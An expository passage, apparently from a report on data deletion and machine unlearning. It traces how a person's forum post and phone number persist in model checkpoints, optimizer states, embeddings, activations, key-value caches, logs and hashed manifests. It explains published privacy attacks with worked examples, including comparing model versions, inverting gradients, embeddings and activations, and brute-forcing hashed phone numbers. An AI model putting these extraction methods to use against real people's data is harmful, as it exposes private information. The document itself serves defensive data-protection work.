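They also scored the documents at 24 checkpoints. Documents used in the first 4,000 of almost 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training, so some intermediate checkpoint held at least about five times as much evidence of them as the final model. A single forum post is still not easy to detect, but the checkpoints just after batch 90,000 are better places to look for it than the released model.

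### How two versions can expose a deleted record

Comparing two versions reveals the most when they differ only in the record someone is looking for, which is what a good deletion produces. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees as €50,000. One leaves, and the company publishes a new average of €48,000 for the other nine. Neither average by itself reveals anyone's salary, but the ten salaries add up to €500,000 and the nine to €432,000, so the person who left earned €68,000.

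Researchers have compared versions of a model to learn about its training data since at least 2020, when Salem and colleagues reconstructed training examples from changes in a model's answers after an update. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used a model's answers before and after unlearning to identify whose data had been removed. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how Gao and colleagues later reconstructed deleted examples and their labels from the outputs of both versions.

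Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the problem affects even very simple models. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding the results. Let *β⁺* be the weights before a deletion, *β⁻* the weights after retraining without the record, and *x* the deleted record. Then

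*C*(*β⁺* − *β⁻*) = *αx*

where *C* is a table of sums that describes how the features vary together in the training data, and *α* is a single number.

Take a model that predicts rent as an amount per person plus a fixed amount, based on ten households of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 people. Someone deletes the household of three, and the developer retrains the model:

1. The attacker subtracts the new weights from the old ones. Suppose the amount per person differs by €10 and the fixed amount is unchanged, so the difference is (10, 0).
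2. The attacker multiplies it by *C*. The squares of the household sizes add up to 60, the sizes to 20, and there are 10 households. This gives 60 × 10 + 20 × 0 = 600 and 20 × 10 + 10 × 0 = 200.
3. The result is the deleted record multiplied by the unknown *α*. The fixed amount works like a feature that equals 1 for every household, so its entry, 200, must be *α*. Dividing 600 by 200 gives 3, the size of the deleted household.

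A real attacker wouldn't know *C*, but Bertran and colleagues estimated it from similar data about other people. On models that predicted income from US census survey data, they reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly. When they tried to tell from a single linear model who was in its training data, the results were close to guessing. The models had been fully retrained after each deletion, so imperfect unlearning can't explain the leak.

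### Language models after exact unlearning

A language model has no such formula, but an attacker can compare the two versions' probabilities in a similar way. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker the beginning of a deleted text and both versions of the model. At each step in generating the rest, their method raises the probability of tokens that the old version favours more than the new one does. With the setting they used for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, a token's score is the square of its old probability divided by its new probability.

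Suppose that after "call Marta Keller on", the old version assigns a probability of 5% to "555" and 10% to a wrong token, so on its own it would most likely produce the wrong number. The retrained version assigns only 0.5% to "555" but still assigns 10% to the wrong token. Dividing the square of the old probability by the new one gives a score of 0.05² / 0.005 = 0.5 for "555" and 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1 for the wrong token, so the attacker picks "555".

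To test the method, they fine-tuned models on a dataset, then started again from the same base model and fine-tuned it with a tenth of the data removed. The table shows the share of deleted texts that the attacker completed exactly.

| Deleted texts | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
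| Fictional authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictional authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Synthetic medical records | Not specified | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new version alone reveals almost nothing about the deleted data, so the deletion worked. The extra leakage comes from having both the old and new versions. Adding ten times as much unrelated data during retraining reduced this leakage only slightly, and random noise stopped it only at levels that badly damaged the model. However, the models were trained on a small dataset two or three times over, and the attacker already knew part of each text. Having both versions also helped less when the old model had memorised the data more thoroughly, since more could then be extracted from that model alone. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to one post among trillions of tokens.

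Approximate unlearning can make deleted data even easier to recover. A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *TRACE* compares these rows before and after unlearning to identify tokens likely to be involved, then assembles them into sentences to which the old version assigns a much higher probability than the new one. It requires the full weights of both versions but no knowledge of the deleted text. On two datasets and several models, it recovered between 61% and 96% of the deleted samples exactly. The models had recently been fine-tuned on those samples, which makes recovery easier.

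Deleting some people's data from a model can expose information about others who did not request deletion. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning can reveal whether examples outside the deleted set were in the training data, including in tests on a small language model.

Anyone with a fine-tuned model and its base model can make the same before-and-after comparison, even if nothing has been deleted. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) used such a pair to detect 82.6% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2 when the training changed all of its weights, but only 1.5% when it trained a low-rank adapter. The lower rate is reassuring for customers of the instrument marketplace, whose messages were used to train an adapter, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

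### When access control is enough

If Marta's post is deleted from the current model but the old version is kept, someone who can obtain both may be able to learn more about her than if nothing had been deleted. People who can use only the new version can find out less about her. How much the added risk matters depends on who can obtain both versions.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that in practice an attacker should not be able to get both the original model and the version produced after the deletion, because compliance normally requires a company to overwrite the original immediately. But *TRACE* describes companies retaining old versions, and overwriting doesn't help against someone who downloaded the model or saved its output probabilities before the deletion.

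A developer that keeps the old version can restrict access to it. For an internal checkpoint, this greatly reduces the risk that outsiders will compare the two versions, though engineers with access to the archive and the current model still could. Restricting access is a less convincing substitute for deletion because the old version is a risk even without the new one. In the test on news articles, 10.1% of the deleted texts could be extracted from the old Phi-1.5 alone, about 25 times as many as from the new version. A company may need the old model for a few days in case the update fails, but that is a reason to set a deletion date. Deleting all the affected checkpoints solves both problems. Clean checkpoints can stay, since comparing one with a properly retrained model can't reveal a post that neither was trained on.

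The objection also has a legal version. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, exclude before-and-after comparisons from their analysis because these rely on information published before the deletion request, which in their view the right to be forgotten doesn't cover. This is a reasonable limit on a company's duties for copies that outsiders already have, but Article 17 of the GDPR still applies to a checkpoint that the company itself stores if it contains personal data.

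An auditor checking the deletion may want to compare the two versions for the same reason an attacker would. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a gap large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal membership if users can see it. A model that responds to Marta's name with a standard refusal also reveals information, even without an older version to compare it with.

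### Models that keep changing

Some developers keep training a model on new data rather than treating it as finished. Graßhoff and colleagues describe the result as a branching graph of versions, in which each version depends on its predecessors and therefore on all the data used to train them. A deletion request that affects one version also affects every version built on it.

Suppose a developer updates its model every month, Marta's post enters the training data in March, and she asks for its deletion in September. The January and February versions were trained before her post was added, but the seven versions from March to September are affected. If the developer unlearns her post only in the September version, later updates will start from the corrected weights, but the six older versions remain affected, as does any branch made from them, such as a version for Spain that split off in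 June and has been updated separately since. Going back to the February version and retraining without her post would remove its influence, but the developer would have to repeat seven months of training.

One successful extraction test isn't enough for a model that is trained further, because Borkar and colleagues found that later data can make an old e-mail address extractable. Deletions can also expose other people's data. The researchers extracted e-mail addresses from a model, removed them from the data and fine-tuned the base model again. The same 25,000 prompts then produced other people's addresses that the earlier model had not revealed, and it took four rounds of removal before the prompts produced none. Models retrained without any removals revealed fewer new addresses, so chance doesn't explain the effect. A developer that processes deletions every month should therefore test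 for other people's data as well as for the data it removed.

Some unlearning methods keep partial results from earlier training so that the next deletion takes less computation. Chourasia and Shah show that these stored results can retain deleted data and leak it over a series of later releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They propose a method that stores no such results and adds noise during training.

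### Published checkpoint series

Relatively few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) names OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 as model families with published checkpoints, and much of the evidence on forgetting depends on series like these. If the developer also publishes the training data and its order, as Pythia's did, anyone can work out which checkpoints were saved before and after the model trained on a particular text.

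The developer can't recall copies of published weights that people have downloaded. A corrected release would protect new users, but it would also let anyone who kept the old weights compare the model before and after the correction. Banaei and colleagues found that training data is easier to detect when the model can be compared with a closely matched one. To detect with 80% reliability that a run had used a collection of documents, they needed 87 pairs of used and unused documents when they compared the model with the published checkpoint from before that stage of training. They needed 13 when they compared it with a model whose training differed only in the inserted documents.

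## Optimizer states and gradients

The checkpoint comparisons described so far used only the weights. A full checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, which is computed from the same gradients from which the model may have learned Marta's number. How much of her post the optimizer state contains depends mainly on how soon after her batch the program saved the checkpoint.

### How long a batch stays in Adam's averages

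Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give the following update for each weight θ at step *t*:

1. *m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ
2. *v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²
3. *m̂*ₜ = *m*ₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and *v̂*ₜ = *v*ₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α*m̂*ₜ / (√*v̂*ₜ + ε)

Here *g*ₜ is the current batch's gradient for that weight. The first moment, *m*, is the running average of gradients, and the second moment, *v*, is the running average of their squares. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how much of each old average remains after a step. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small, and line 3 corrects for this. In line 4, the learning rate α roughly limits how far the weight can move, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

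With β₁ = 0.9, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. *Taming Momentum* (2026) rewrites this as moving the average a tenth of the way towards the newest gradient. Substituting line 1 into itself repeatedly gives

*m*ₜ = (1 − β₁)(*g*ₜ + β₁*g*ₜ₋₁ + β₁²*g*ₜ₋₂ + …)

The second moment has the same form, but uses β₂ and squared gradients. A batch's contribution is therefore multiplied by β at every step and halves every ln 0.5 / ln β steps.

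Suppose again that Marta's run has 100,000 batches and her original post is in batch 90,000. The table shows how much of that batch's initial contribution remains later.

| Decay rate | Typical use | Half-life | Left at batch 91,000 | Left at batch 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | First moment | 7 steps | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | Below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 0.95 | Second moment in many language models | 14 steps | 5 × 10⁻²³ | Below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
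| 0.999 | Second moment, as Kingma and Ba suggest | 693 steps | 37% | 0.005% |

The remaining 37% is a fraction of an already small contribution, because with β₂ = 0.999 a new batch supplies only a thousandth of the second moment. A final optimizer state directly reflects only late batches, a few dozen in the first moment and at most several thousand in the second. But this run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 batches, including one immediately after Marta's batch, number 90,000. In that checkpoint, the gradient from her batch supplies a tenth of the first moment, the largest share it ever has.

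The half-life is misleading for weights that later batches don't use. If a model doesn't share its token embedding table with its output layer, a token's row in that table receives a gradient only when the token appears in the batch. If a rare token appears once and then not again for 300 steps, its row in the first moment still holds that one gradient, scaled down. The state can therefore show which rare tokens the run used recently. This matters little when every batch contains millions of tokens, but more in fine-tuning, where most of the vocabulary is missing from any one batch.

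Older data also persists indirectly. Marta's gradient changed the weights, which changed the next gradient, and so on to the end of the run. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, measured this effect in online L-BFGS, an optimizer that stores a fixed-size window of recent changes in its weights and gradients, by deleting randomly chosen data that had already left the window. The error, meaning the distance from the state of a run without that data, was 188 before any replay, 205 after replaying one window's worth of training without the data, and 0.007 after replaying five. Old influence fades predictably in these small problems, which have a single best solution, but that isn't guaranteed when training a language model.

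Some optimizers never discount old gradients. AdaGrad divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so every batch's contribution stays in the sum for the rest of the run. In *Shape of Memory*, Stewart (2026) tested another optimizer with a permanent sum on a problem with two weights. After ten observations were deleted, its performance recovered almost immediately, but its internal state still differed from that of a run that never included them.

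### Recovering a gradient from two saved states

Checkpoints normally omit the gradient, but two consecutive first moments reveal it. Rearranging line 1 of the update gives

*g*ₜ = (*m*ₜ − β₁*m*ₜ₋₁) / (1 − β₁)

If a weight's first moment was 0.020 after one step and 0.023 after the next, the gradient at the second step was (0.023 − 0.9 × 0.020) / 0.1 = 0.05. Repeating this for all 7 billion weights gives the full gradient of the batch. A developer that deletes its gradients but saves the optimizer state at every step can therefore still recover the gradients.

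The formula returns the gradient of the whole batch. If the batch has 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each, this gradient combines the contributions of the about fifteen tokens in Marta's post with those of about 2 million others.

Clipping provides little protection. When the overall size of a batch's gradient exceeds a limit, developers commonly divide every number in it by the same amount. The formula then returns a smaller gradient that points in the same direction. Differential privacy is much stronger because it limits each example's gradient separately.

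Dividing by 0.1 multiplies any rounding error in the saved averages by ten. With 32-bit averages, the error in the recovered gradient is about a millionth of the size of the average. If the developer stores the averages in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the error can reach about 7%.

Wide spacing between checkpoints is a much bigger obstacle. After 1,000 steps, nothing measurable of the earlier first moment remains in the later one, so subtracting it does not help. The later one is a mixture in which the last batch has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the last 22 together about 90%. Marta's post has a weight of only about one ten-thousandth even in the checkpoint saved right after her batch.

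This kind of mixing doesn't always prevent recovery. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) describes a way to recover images from updates that combine several batches under momentum, a running average like Adam's first moment. Recovering a forum post from a mixture of more than 20,000 texts is far harder.

### What gradient inversion has recovered

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from a gradient. Researchers study it mainly in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of data. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), researchers usually assume that the attacker intercepts a gradient and knows the model's architecture and weights. Someone with two consecutive full checkpoints has the same information, since the first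 contains the weights used to compute the gradient.

The basic method for recovering training data from a gradient starts with a random batch and adjusts it until its gradient matches the real one. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), early attacks on text used this method, which came from work on images, to recover part of the training data of BERT, an early language model.

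*DAGER* (2024) introduced a method for recovering text exactly from gradients. In a model's first attention layer, the gradient is a combination of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, all such combinations lie on a plane, and the embedding of any other token would almost certainly lie off it. An attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary and keep those on the plane, then use the second layer's gradient to find their order.

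This works only while the batch has fewer tokens than each embedding has numbers (768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 2 7B). *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers text from larger mixtures by generating candidate sentences and choosing the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. The scores in the table measure matching words for short sentences and matching word sequences for long reviews, with 100 meaning a perfect match.

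| Attack | Model | Text | Examples in the batch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | GPT-2 | Short review sentences | 32 | 98.0 |
| DAGER | GPT-2 | Short review sentences | 64 | 2.8 |
| DAGER | Llama 2 7B | Short review sentences | 128 | 99.7 |
| DAGER | GPT-J-6B | Reviews of up to 512 tokens | 16 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Reviews of up to 512 tokens | 16 | 76.4 |

Larger models can be more exposed because their embeddings are longer. Li and Li still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 long reviews. But a batch of 2 million tokens is about 500 times the limit of the exact method on Llama 2 7B, and neither study tested a batch near that size. A reconstruction of Marta's post could also score highly but miss the phone number, if it got every word right except the digits.

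Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, so the instrument marketplace's adapter is a more plausible target. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 for low-rank adapters with tables 256 numbers wide. The marketplace's tables are only 8 wide, so their gradients have at most eight independent directions, and the exact test would fail with more than about eight tokens in the batch. Other methods may still work. *MineGrad* (2026) uses an adapter's gradients to estimate the average embedding at each position in the text, then looks for the most similar vocabulary entries. In one example, it recovered words from two users' texts using a single combined gradient.

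All of these attacks start from gradients or model updates. No published study appears to have tried to recover training text from saved Adam averages. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reconstructs training images from finished weights and does not examine the saved averages. Models trained with Adam resisted its attacks better than those trained with two other optimizers. The argument that optimizer states leak therefore relies on the algebra above and on attacks against ordinary gradients. It is strong for consecutive saves in a small fine-tuning run and weak for widely spaced checkpoints of a large pre-training run.

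An engineer who already has Marta's post has an easier task than reconstructing it. She could compute the gradient of the advertisement with the real number and with each of 999 invented ones, then check which gradient best matches the saved average. Li and Li use a similar comparison to choose among their candidate sentences. It is unknown whether this method could single out one post among thousands, so a developer can't rule it out based on failed reconstructions alone.

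### Deletion from the full state or only from the output

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) distinguishes two standards of deletion. Full-state deletion, which the paper calls perfect unlearning, requires everything the training algorithm saves to be statistically indistinguishable from what retraining without the data would have produced. Observable-output deletion applies this test only to what the developer publishes, so the developer can keep a secret state that fails it.

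Their method shows why a developer might want a secret state. After a deletion request, the program continues training from its current weights on the remaining data for a few steps. It then publishes the weights with enough random noise to hide any remaining difference from a retrained model. If the program saves the weights without the noise, it can process the next request faster, but those weights may reveal traces of deleted data. Saving only the noisy weights avoids this, but each deletion then takes more computation. The guarantees apply to convex models, a simple class that excludes language models.

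If the developer retrains without Marta's post and releases the new model but leaves the old optimizer state on an archive disk, it meets the observable-output standard but not the full-state one. Neel and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a secret state requires more trust in the developer's security. Chourasia and Shah showed that stored partial results can leak deleted data through future releases even if nobody steals them, and a secret optimizer state can do the same.

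Article 17 of the GDPR covers stored personal data whether or not users can see its effects, so observable output is the wrong test for deciding which files to erase. The full-state standard goes further than the GDPR because it would also require the developer to remove traces of Marta's influence that reveal nothing about her.

Optimizer state also matters if training continues, because two runs with identical weights can diverge. Suppose the next batch gives one weight a gradient of zero, and that weight's first moment is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the other. Adam will move the weight down in the first run and up in the second. X's replay system therefore counts a deletion as exact only if the optimizer state also matches bit for bit.

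Keeping an old optimizer state after correcting the weights can undo much of the benefit of the correction. When Stewart deleted recent data from L-BFGS and corrected only the weights, the error immediately fell from 331 to 123. But the total error over the following steps fell by less than 2%, because the uncorrected state kept affecting the updates. Adam's averages would lose the deleted batch's direct contribution at the rates in the first table, but by then that contribution would already have changed the weights.

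### Discarding or keeping optimizer states

The optimizer state isn't needed to run a finished model, so the simplest policy is to delete it when training ends. For the developer with fifty full checkpoints, this would free 2.8 of 4.9 TB. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) also supports this policy, because it judges a deletion by everything the system still stores, including intermediate models and auxiliary information. Under the paper's definition, data that a system neither used nor kept needs no unlearning, which gives developers a reason to store less.

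Deleting the optimizer state can disrupt training if the developer later resumes it. With both of Adam's running averages reset to zero, its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost the full learning rate, however small that gradient is. Developers can limit the disruption by starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. People who fine-tune published models usually manage without the original optimizer state because few releases include it. It is less clear how much a reset would disrupt a large pre-training run.

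A developer with exact records may be able to keep only some optimizer states and rebuild the others when needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) points out that if training is deterministic, the program can rebuild any optimizer state by replaying the run from an earlier saved point. Rebuilding the state at batch 95,000 from a full checkpoint at batch 89,000 would take 6,000 steps. Discarding all optimizer states is risky, because a clean checkpoint without its optimizer state can't support an exact replay after a deletion.

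The other policy is to keep optimizer states under the same controls as weights, with encryption, restricted access, a registry entry and a deletion date. Developers would have to choose this policy themselves, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice clearly requires it. The policy makes sense for a model that the developer definitely plans to train further, and for the few checkpoints it keeps for replay. For every other checkpoint, it is better to discard the state, because keeping a file with no further use creates a needless risk of a leak, even if a leak is unlikely.

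When a developer deletes an affected checkpoint, it should delete the optimizer state too, even if the weights prompted the deletion. This is easy to miss with sharded checkpoints, which can store the two in separate files. If the developer deleted only the weight files from the batch 90,000 checkpoint, it would keep the optimizer averages in which Marta's batch has its largest direct share.

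## Caches, embeddings, logs and backups

Even if the developer deleted every checkpoint saved after batch 200, along with its optimizer state, Marta's post would remain in many other files. Tokenised shards, packed batches and backups are copies of it in another format. Embeddings, stored activations and key-value caches contain numbers that a model computed from it. Manifests, loss logs and crash dumps describe the run, but some also contain pieces of the data.

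### Tokenised shards and packed batches

Tokenisation is reversible, so it deletes nothing. Developers usually store the tokens of many documents end to end in large files called shards, with an index of where each document begins. If the vocabulary has at most 65,536 entries, each token takes two bytes, so Marta's fifteen-token post takes thirty.

Decoding the shards and searching the text for "Keller" is safer than tokenising the name and searching for its token IDs. Many tokenisers give a word different IDs depending on whether a space precedes it, so a search for one set of IDs can miss her name.

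Packing makes the search harder. The training program reads sequences of a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens, so a packing step joins short documents and splits long ones. A split in the middle of Marta's number could leave "call Marta Keller on 555" at the end of one sequence and "0142" at the start of the next. A program that searches each sequence separately would miss the full number.

Deleting the post is ordinary data management. The developer can overwrite its thirty bytes with a filler token that the training program ignores, which keeps every other text in its place. Cutting the tokens out would shift everything after them, and X found that repacking the remaining examples changes the weights a run produces.

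### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a separate model computes for a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers use embeddings to find near-duplicates in a corpus, and chatbots use them to search documents. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that organisations that store only embeddings to reduce the personal data they hold may still be keeping recoverable text.

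Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that text could be recovered from embeddings. Their program, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference from the stored embedding to improve the guess. The attacker doesn't need the embedding model's weights but must be able to submit texts to it, and must first train Vec2Text on millions of examples. The 2023 results in the table used up to 50 rounds of correction and a wider search at each round, while Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds and no wider search, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

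| Study | Embedding model | Text | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
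| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related instructions | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Health-related instructions | 60–80 characters | 14.8% |

Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer, but a reconstruction with a few wrong words can still expose someone. On short extracts from clinical notes with invented names, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names or numbers survived, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a phone number. Attacks are also getting easier to set up. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need separate training for each embedding model, though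 it recovers the key meaning of a text and not necessarily its exact words.

Marta's post has 48 characters, fewer than any text in the 2026 test. Someone who knew its wording but not her number could embed the sentence with each of the ten million possible seven-digit numbers and compare the results with the stored embedding, without having to invert it. The correct number should give the closest match. Computing the embeddings would take about 150 million tokens, which would cost $15 at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's service.

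Adding random noise to embeddings offers some protection. In the 2023 study, a small amount of noise reduced the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value but made searches only about 2% worse. The study tested noise only against its own attack, not against systematic guessing. Noise is therefore a reasonable precaution for embeddings that a company may keep, but a poor substitute for deletion.

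Deleting an embedding is straightforward. If the developer stored a document identifier with each embedding, it can delete the embedding together with the post. Otherwise, it can recompute the embedding of Marta's post and search for the nearest matches, which these databases are built to do. Some databases only mark an entry as deleted and leave its numbers on disk until they rebuild their index, so the developer should check that the rebuild has happened.

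### Stored activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. In ordinary training they last for seconds, but researchers sometimes save them to study a model or train another one. Saved activations can reveal much more than a saved gradient, because a gradient combines all the texts in a batch while activations have a separate row for each token. In a model with layers 4,096 numbers wide, one layer's activations for Marta's fifteen tokens take up 123 kB at two bytes per number, about 2,500 times the size of the post.

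Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that standard language models almost surely give different prompts different activations, and that training preserves this property. In about five billion comparisons between prompts, they found no two with the same activations.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It relies on the fact that a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it:

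1. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through the model until one produces the stored activations. For Marta's post, this might be "Selling".
2. The attacker keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position.
3. The attacker repeats this until the end of the text.

Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would be slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered all the 10-token test prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, taking about two minutes for Mistral and about nine for Llama. On average, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary at each position. Storing the activations less precisely wouldn't reliably prevent recovery, since the method still works if the error is less than half the distance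 between the two most similar candidates.

The attack requires the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. In theory, the last token's activations alone identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from them. Their prompts were short, but the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that researchers recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

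*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested another method on GPT-2. At its most thorough setting, the method recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most of its errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. The attacker can also tell whether the method has worked, because a wrong token produces activations that don't match the stored ones. A phone number that reproduces Marta's stored activations at every position is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas one generated from a model's weights could be a lucky guess.

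Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should treat stored activations as the user's own text for data protection purposes. They note that Hamburg's argument about anonymous models covers weights but not activations. Their conclusion is convincing when the developer still has the model that produced the activations.

To delete Marta's post from a file of activations, the developer has to remove the whole sequence that contained it, not just her fifteen rows, because the activations of later tokens also depend on hers. If the file records which document each sequence came from, this is no harder than deleting rows from a database. Otherwise, the developer can delete the file and recompute the activations from the cleaned corpus.

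### Key-value caches

When a language model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. This key-value cache saves it from processing the whole text again for every new token. The model creates these caches when the developer tests it or uses it to generate data, and in every conversation after release. Many last only minutes, but hosts also move them to other storage and reuse them. Marta's number enters a cache if a customer types it or an engineer puts it in a test prompt.

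Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that hosts almost always keep these caches unencrypted because encryption slows the service. The researchers tried to reconstruct 1,000 real chat prompts from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their most successful attack first uses known prompts to learn how close a correct match should be, then tests one token at a time, as SIPIT does.

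An attacker with the same weights as the host recovered the prompts almost perfectly from the first, middle or last layer. With only the base version of a fine-tuned model, the similarity between the original and recovered prompts was 0.89 out of 1 for the first layer, 0.26 for the middle one and 0.76 for the last. When the attacker used the original LLaMA 7B against Llama 2 7B, a separately trained model, similarity fell below 0.1. Deleting the checkpoint that produced a cache therefore isn't enough to make the cache safe, because an attacker may be able to recover the prompts with a closely related checkpoint.

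Luo and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak, a defence that scrambles the cache with secret calculations and randomly shuffles the tokens within each block. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders. In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke this defence in *When Shuffling Fails* by sending the model a prompt that repeated a single token. All the rows of data in the block are then identical, so shuffling changes only the position of one special marker, and only 16 different results are possible. The attacker can use these results to work out the secret calculations and then unscramble other users' blocks.

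The attack recovered all the tokens in 3,000 real prompts, but not their order within each block. In a separate test on invented passwords, card numbers and similar data, it picked the correct value out of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attacker must be able to read the cache and send prompts that the host protects with the same secrets. Changing the secrets stops the attacker from reusing what they have learned. Yi and colleagues recommend encrypting the cache instead, and show that this works in a widely used serving program.

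Caches can also leak information to people who can't read them. A host may speed up replies by reusing one user's cache for another user whose prompt begins with the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks in which someone sends guesses at another user's prompt and checks which ones trigger this reuse. Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because the attacker has to guess a whole block of 16 tokens at once. That is true when the text is unknown, but someone who knew all of Marta's message except the last four digits of her number would have only 10,000 possibilities to try. Limiting reuse to one user's session prevents the attack but makes the service slower.

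Some newer models replace part of the key-value cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with each token. Fu, Liu and colleagues examined what this state retains in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). Using a random 0.15% of the state in one small model, they identified which of four private facts a prompt had contained 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. They could still infer the information after the conversation had moved on to public topics. The tests used synthetic people and a choice between known options, so they don't show that anyone could reconstruct a phone number.

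The host should delete the key-value cache or recurrent state for the whole conversation and, if the conversation has to continue, compute a new one from the remaining text. Removing individual entries from a key-value cache isn't enough because later entries depend on earlier tokens, as later stored activations also do. A recurrent state has no separate entry for each token. A short automatic expiry time will handle most of these deletions without anyone having to search for Marta's data.

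### Loss logs, sample outputs and crash dumps

A typical loss log contains one number per batch, averaged over about a thousand examples, and reveals nothing useful about Marta. Some developers also log the loss for each example, which shows how well the model predicted her post at different points in training. Membership inference uses this kind of evidence, so the developer should delete her entries along with the post.

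Sample outputs are a more obvious problem because they may include her number. Engineers often save them in an experiment tracker, a service that collects charts and results from many runs. The developer can search the tracker for her name and number, but it also has to search anywhere else engineers paste results, such as emails and presentations.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed. If the program crashes while processing Marta's batch, the dump can contain her tokens, their activations and a gradient computed from as few as eight texts. Information that would have disappeared within seconds may stay on disk for years. Dumps are difficult to edit reliably, and engineers don't need them once they have found the fault, so the best approach is to delete the whole file by a fixed date.

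### A manifest that contains only a hash

Suppose the developer has deleted Marta's post but still has the manifest, which contains only a batch number and a hash for each example. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from the example's text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the text.

Marta's entry records that the run used something she wrote, so whether it is still personal data depends mainly on whether the developer could realistically link the hash to her.

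If the developer hashed only her phone number, it can easily make that connection. A modern GPU can hash all ten million seven-digit numbers in under a second and find the one that matches. Hashing the whole post gives little more protection, because someone who knows the usual wording of such advertisements can try different names and numbers.

The text of a long and unusual page is much harder to guess from its hash. But anyone with a copy of the page, perhaps from a web archive or the vendor that scraped it, can hash the copy and look for that hash in the manifest. If no copy is realistically available and nobody could guess the text, the developer has a good argument that the hash is anonymous.

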